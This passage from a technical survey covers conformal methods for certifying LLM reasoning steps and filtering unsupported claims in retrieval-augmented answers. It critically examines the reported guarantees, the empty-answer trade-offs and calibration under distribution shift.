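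Training may have made the score measure how much reasoning resembles a good argument instead of whether it is correct. Graph connectivity and position were among its most influential features, and Hittesdorf and colleagues warn that it may do worse on reasoning that is well structured but wrong.

### Repairing an argument

Filtering can only shorten an answer, but the system in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* can replace failed steps because it checks scientific text while a language model is writing it. After each step, rule-based tests check for violations such as broken conservation laws, and a neural model judges whether the step follows from what came before. If a step fails, the language model writes another from the steps already accepted. The system builds a dependency graph as it goes and calibrates a threshold on it.

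On PhyX, a set of physics problems with images, the paper reports that 91.7% of the output was scientifically valid, compared with 76.8% for plain GPT-4. But the system scored higher without the graph, on both accuracy (53.1% against 50.1%) and validity (92.1% against 91.7%). The paper also gives GPT-4's accuracy as 43.5% in one place and 45.8% in another. The proof outline relies on the graph being a fixed function of the question and the finished answer. The system changes answers when it rewrites steps, so the calibration answers would have to come from the same loop with the same settings. The results are weak evidence that graph-based guarantees improve self-correction.

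A solution's order offers a simpler way to keep each step's support. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, keep the opening steps of a solution up to the first one whose risk score exceeds a threshold, and discard everything from there on. They choose the highest threshold for which

(1 + number of calibration solutions whose kept steps contain an error) / (n+1) ≤ α

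Under exchangeability, the probability that a new solution's kept steps contain a labelled error is then at most α. The risk scores can come from any verifier.

In one of their examples, a boy has 90 cards, loses 8 and buys 14. The model's third step leaves out the loss and gives a total of 104. This step had a risk score of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so the method removed it and every step after it, keeping only the first two. The later steps calculate a percentage from the wrong total but had scores below 0.05, so a filter that applied the threshold to each step separately would have kept them. The drawback of the method is that when it flags a correct step by mistake, it also discards every correct step after it.

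Cheung and colleagues compared this with a method that keeps either the whole solution or nothing, at α = 0.05. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, their method kept 82% of the steps and the alternative kept 78%. On arithmetic problems, the figures were 97% and 96%. They then asked four models to finish the solutions. In five of eight combinations of model and dataset, the certified openings led to higher final accuracy than the best alternative input, by up to 5.5 percentage points. In the other three, accuracy was about one point lower. Llama 3.1 did worse with the certified openings on both datasets, possibly because a related model had written the original solutions and Llama 3.1 tended to repeat that model's mistakes.

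The point at which a solution was cut off affected repair accuracy more than the method used to choose that point. For solutions that contained an error, giving the model an opening that stopped at or before the last sound step raised repair accuracy by about six points over giving it only the question. Openings that included the error lowered accuracy by 20 points from the same baseline. The guarantee limits how often such openings occur.

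## Filtering answers built on retrieved documents, and where the guarantee fails

Most of the claim scores described so far depend on what language models learned in training. A model trained on almost no text about a minor politician cannot write a reliable biography of her or judge whether one is accurate. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) helps with both tasks, because the model answers from documents fetched for the question and the filter can compare each claim with the same documents.

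### Scoring claims by their closeness to a document

Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, built a filter called Conformal-RAG on this idea. It turns the question, the claims and the documents into embeddings and compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For a question x, a claim c and retrieved documents d, the claim score is

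R(c) = max(0, max over d of sim(x, d) · sim(c, d))

Suppose the search returns two documents. The first has a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.6 to the claim, and the second has 0.5 and 0.9. The products are 0.48 and 0.45, so the claim's score is the larger product, 0.48. A claim scores highly only if a single document is similar to both the claim and the question.

Calibration works as in Mohri and Hashimoto's method, with a separate threshold for each group of questions if the groups are known. GPT-4o labels the calibration claims using the question, a reference answer and the documents. This saves hand-labelling, but the guarantee again depends on a model's labels.

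On FActScore biographies at an 85% target, Conformal-RAG removed only 8.9% of claims, while a version of Mohri and Hashimoto's method that relied on the model's own knowledge removed 86.8%. Much of this gain probably comes from better answers rather than from the new score. Feng and colleagues note that at looser targets the filter could often keep nearly everything, because a model given retrieved documents makes fewer false claims. Their summary figure of up to 60% more claims kept is hard to reconcile with the biography results, where Conformal-RAG kept almost seven times as many.

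The score measures a sentence's relevance to the documents rather than its truth. One test question asked how soon someone can take Tylenol after a cocktail. The filter removed the true statement that no exact waiting time exists because it scored 0.231, below the 0.257 threshold for the 75% target. That deletion loses some content but does no harm. Keeping a false sentence is more worrying, and a sentence with the wrong dose can be almost as close to a document as one with the right dose. Noh and colleagues object that the approach shifts conformal inference from the language model to the embedding model and the retriever.

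The retriever can also invalidate the guarantee. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, applied conformal prediction one step earlier, to select passages that probably come from the correct source. This improved answer quality by up to 6% on some datasets, but they warn that the guarantee does not hold in general because exchangeability depends on how the retriever is set up.

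### What survives when the documents are right

Chen and colleagues removed retrieval as a factor by giving the model reference material they assumed was sufficient. For biographies this was the person's Wikipedia page, and for Natural Questions it was the annotated long answer. For MATH problems, GPT-5 nano wrote notes on the knowledge each problem requires. GPT-5 nano also split the answers into claims, labelled them and merged the claims that remained after filtering.

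Since empty answers count as correct, a filter that deletes every claim gets a perfect factuality rate. Chen and colleagues therefore added the non-empty rate (the share of answers that keep at least one claim) and factuality among non-empty answers. They also measured sufficient correctness, meaning whether the filtered answer still contains enough correct information to answer the question.

At strict targets, every scoring method kept few of the true claims, and many answers were empty or had too little left to be useful, even though the model had been given the information it needed. Chen and colleagues also calculated sufficient correctness relative to the answers that were sufficient before filtering. This rate could not be lower than the plain one, because their formula divides the same count by a smaller total. They nevertheless took the fact that it was at least as high throughout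 as a sign that filtering largely preserves useful content.

Larger scoring models did not reliably help. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as the 32-billion version on all three datasets. Asking for a number instead of a yes or no improved the scores, and so did averaging five responses. Asking the model to reason step by step had no consistent effect.

Small entailment models, which are trained to judge whether one text supports another, did as well as or better than the large scorers on biographies. On MATH, the large scorers kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty. Chen and colleagues report that the large scorers need more than 100 times as much computation, but the figures in their table give a ratio of about 29, with 1.44 × 10¹³ operations for a call to gpt-oss-20b and 4.9 × 10¹¹ for the entailment model DeBERTa. The discrepancy probably arises because the large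 scorers average five responses per claim, which would raise the ratio to about 147, although the paper does not make this connection.

The labels are also uncertain. Two graduate students checked 200 biography claims and agreed with each other on 73% of them. GPT-5 nano agreed with one student on 76.5% and with the other on 77%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model judges claims as well as a person does, which seems fair. But a second careful reader would still dispute about a quarter of the labels behind a 95% guarantee.

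### Why an empty answer counts as a success

Many questions need more than one search. Rehman and Yeh's *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies systems that search up to three times, with a language model rewriting the query after each search based on the results so far. A month later, in October 2026, Rehman and Yeh studied agent-led retrieval, in which the model decides after each search whether to search again or answer.

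Both studies use the Conformal-RAG score. In the agent-led version, a document found by a follow-up search keeps its similarity score for the follow-up query, which may be quite different from the user's question. A passage can therefore count as highly relevant because it matched the agent's query, even if the agent searched for the wrong thing.

The experiments are small, with only 60 questions per dataset, 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. Rehman and Yeh repeated the split 100 times, but always with the same 60 answers, so the averages look more precise than they are. Each language model also judged the claims in its own answers, which makes comparisons between models unreliable.

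In the multi-hop study, between 56% and 76% of unfiltered answers were fully supported, depending on the model and dataset. At a 95% target this rose to between 96% and 97%, but only 10% to 51% of answers still contained any text. The agent-led study shows the same trade-off with a newer model. These are its results for GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions:

| Target | Non-empty rate | Retention | Non-empty answers fully supported |
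|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65.33% |
| 80% | 79.27% | 62.95% | 78.06% |
| 90% | 51.37% | 36.04% | 84.53% |
| 95% | 17.23% | 10.72% | 89.14% |

In the last row, fewer than one question in five gets an answer, and the answers that remain fall short of 95%. To see how the method can still meet its target, let N be the event that the filter keeps at least one claim and S the event that every claim it keeps is supported. An empty answer satisfies S automatically, so

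P(S) = 1 − P(N) + P(N) · P(S | N)

For GPT-6 Luna this is 1 − 0.1723 + 0.1723 × 0.8914, or about 98%. Out of 100 questions, roughly 83 count as successes because the answer is empty, and another 15 because the remaining text is sound.

The 98% is probably a little high. The 89.14% is an average of the rates from each split, so a split with two surviving answers counts as much as one with twenty. With 30 calibration answers, the theory predicts an overall rate of 30/31, or 96.8%.

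None of this contradicts the theorem, which limits errors across all filtered answers, empty ones included. It does not set the same limit for the answers that a user actually gets to read. Only those answers can contain errors, so the guarantee implies no more than

P(error | N) ≤ α / P(N)

If α = 0.05 and 17.23% of answers are non-empty, up to 29% of those non-empty answers could contain an unsupported claim. If only 5% of answers were non-empty, all of them could contain an unsupported claim and the guarantee would still hold.

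GPT-4o-mini came close to this in the multi-hop study. On Natural Questions at the 95% target, 96.43% of its filtered answers counted as fully supported, but only 9.70% were non-empty. Empty answers count as fully supported, so all the failures (3.57% of the total) were among the non-empty answers, and only about 63% of those were fully supported. Rehman and Yeh report 71.72%, which differs because they again average over splits. Both figures are within the range for unfiltered answers in the same study.

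Stricter filtering did not make the surviving claims more reliable in this case. The share of kept claims that were supported fell from 87% at the 80% target to 82% at the 95% target. The highest-scored claims were evidently no more likely to be supported than the rest, as one might expect from a score that measures relevance.

Part of the loss comes from the small calibration sets. With 30 answers and a 95% target, the calibration rule picks the 30th smallest value, which is the score of the highest-scored unsupported claim in the set. A single overrated claim can therefore set a threshold that removes every claim from most answers. With 1,000 calibration answers, the rule would ignore the 49 highest values. More data would make the threshold more stable, but it would not correct a score that ranks claims badly.

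*CiteGuard* limits the false-discovery rate, the expected share of accepted claims that are false, instead of requiring whole answers to be free of errors. On Natural Questions and the fact-checking dataset FEVER, it reduced this share from 28–31% to below 10% and kept 86–92% of the supported claims. This retains far more text, but a long answer that meets the 10% limit may still contain a false claim or two.

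### When the calibration data do not match

The results above concern questions and answers like those used for calibration. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the two differ. They had Qwen3-4B answer questions from the three datasets, then calibrated the filter either on 50 of its own answers or on the hand-labelled GPT-4 claims from Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments. With the GPT-4 claims, factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict, and the drop on MATH was large.

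Some entailment scorers appeared to withstand the change, but they did so by deleting most of the true claims, and they did worse when Llama-3.2-3B replaced Qwen. Calibration data therefore have to come from the same answering model and scorer as the deployed system. A company that updates its model needs new labels, even if its users keep asking the same questions.

In a harsher test, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods. GPT-5 nano rewrote each claim until it judged that it might have produced the result itself. Factuality fell sharply as the share of planted claims rose to 10%, 25% and 50%. On MATH, where changing one number is enough to make a step false, it dropped quickly even at 10%. Because these claims were selected to be convincing, the test measures how well the filter works on unusually deceptive errors, not typical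 ones.

The obvious repair is to plant false claims in the calibration answers too. When 25% of the test claims were planted, calibrating with the same share brought factuality back to the target, but calibrating with 10% left it well below. This repair requires knowing roughly how many deceptive claims to expect and what they look like. Even with the right share, many more answers came out empty, because the scores could not separate the planted claims from true ones and the threshold removed both.

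### Reweighting the calibration answers

If only the mix of questions has changed, a less drastic correction is available. Suppose hard questions make up 20% of the calibration set but 60% of what users ask. Each hard calibration answer should then count three times, and each easy one half. In general the weight is

r(x) = (frequency of x in use) / (frequency of x in calibration)

Cherian and colleagues' conditional method also covers such changes, but only if the functions chosen in advance describe them. A classifier trained to tell calibration questions from new ones can instead provide the weights, without needing labels for the new answers.

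Noh and colleagues tried this with MACI, their method based on products of claim scores. They sorted medical answers by how consistent they were with repeated answers from a model, calibrated on the more reliable ones and tested on the rest. A classifier estimated the weights from the consistency scores and from the lengths of the question and answer. They then redrew the calibration set according to these weights and ran MACI as usual. At a 90% target, the results were as follows:

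| Risk of false claims | Success rate, original | Success rate, reweighted | Retention, original | Retention, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 85% | 93% | 57% | 35% |
| Medium | 82% | 94% | 55% | 27% |
| High | 88% | 89% | 39% | 38% |

Retention halved in the medium-risk group, although Noh and colleagues describe it as comparable. Some loss was unavoidable, since the original filter kept more text partly by missing its target. But the reweighted filter also removed more text than a 90% target required.

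Reweighting assumes that answers with the same features are as likely to contain errors as before, and that the weights are accurate. Planted falsehoods violate the first assumption, because they make an answer less reliable without necessarily changing its length or topic. Reweighting also cannot correct for a kind of question that is missing from the calibration set. In this experiment the classifier ranked a random test question above a random calibration question about 94% of the time, so the two sets had little in common and the correction relied heavily on a few unusual answers.

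Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, address a problem with using whole prompts as features. They turn each prompt into an embedding of 384 numbers and train the classifier on that. Ordinary weighted conformal prediction reserves some weight for the new case and treats its unknown score as infinitely bad, much as the n+1 does in the original rule. For an unfamiliar prompt, this reserved weight can outweigh the whole calibration set, and the method then has to accept every possible answer. Lin and colleagues limit the reserved weight by setting it to the largest weight of any calibration example.

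In exchange they get a weaker guarantee:

P(correct answer in the set) ≥ 1 − α − Σ E[πᵢ · TVᵢ]

Here πᵢ is the share of the total weight given to calibration example i, and TVᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of scores would change if that example and the new case swapped places. Under exchangeability a swap changes nothing, so the last term is zero, and with equal weights the usual guarantee holds. Otherwise the shortfall is unknown, because measuring it would require labels from the new domain. Lin and colleagues show that the shortfall is small if prompts with nearby embeddings have similar score distributions and the heavily weighted examples lie close to the new prompt. The method also needs a batch of unlabelled prompts from the new domain, so it can't be used for the first question on an unexpected subject.

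Lin and colleagues tested the new method on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, by calibrating on one subject and testing on another. They ran all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects on 16 open models, with a 90% target. For several models, standard calibration missed this target in more than half of the pairs. The new method raised the median success rate for every model, most of all where standard calibration had done worst, and the sets of possible answers grew only modestly. They did not test open-ended answers, which they expect to need new scores and new ways of measuring success, so it is unknown how much text the method would delete from a written answer.
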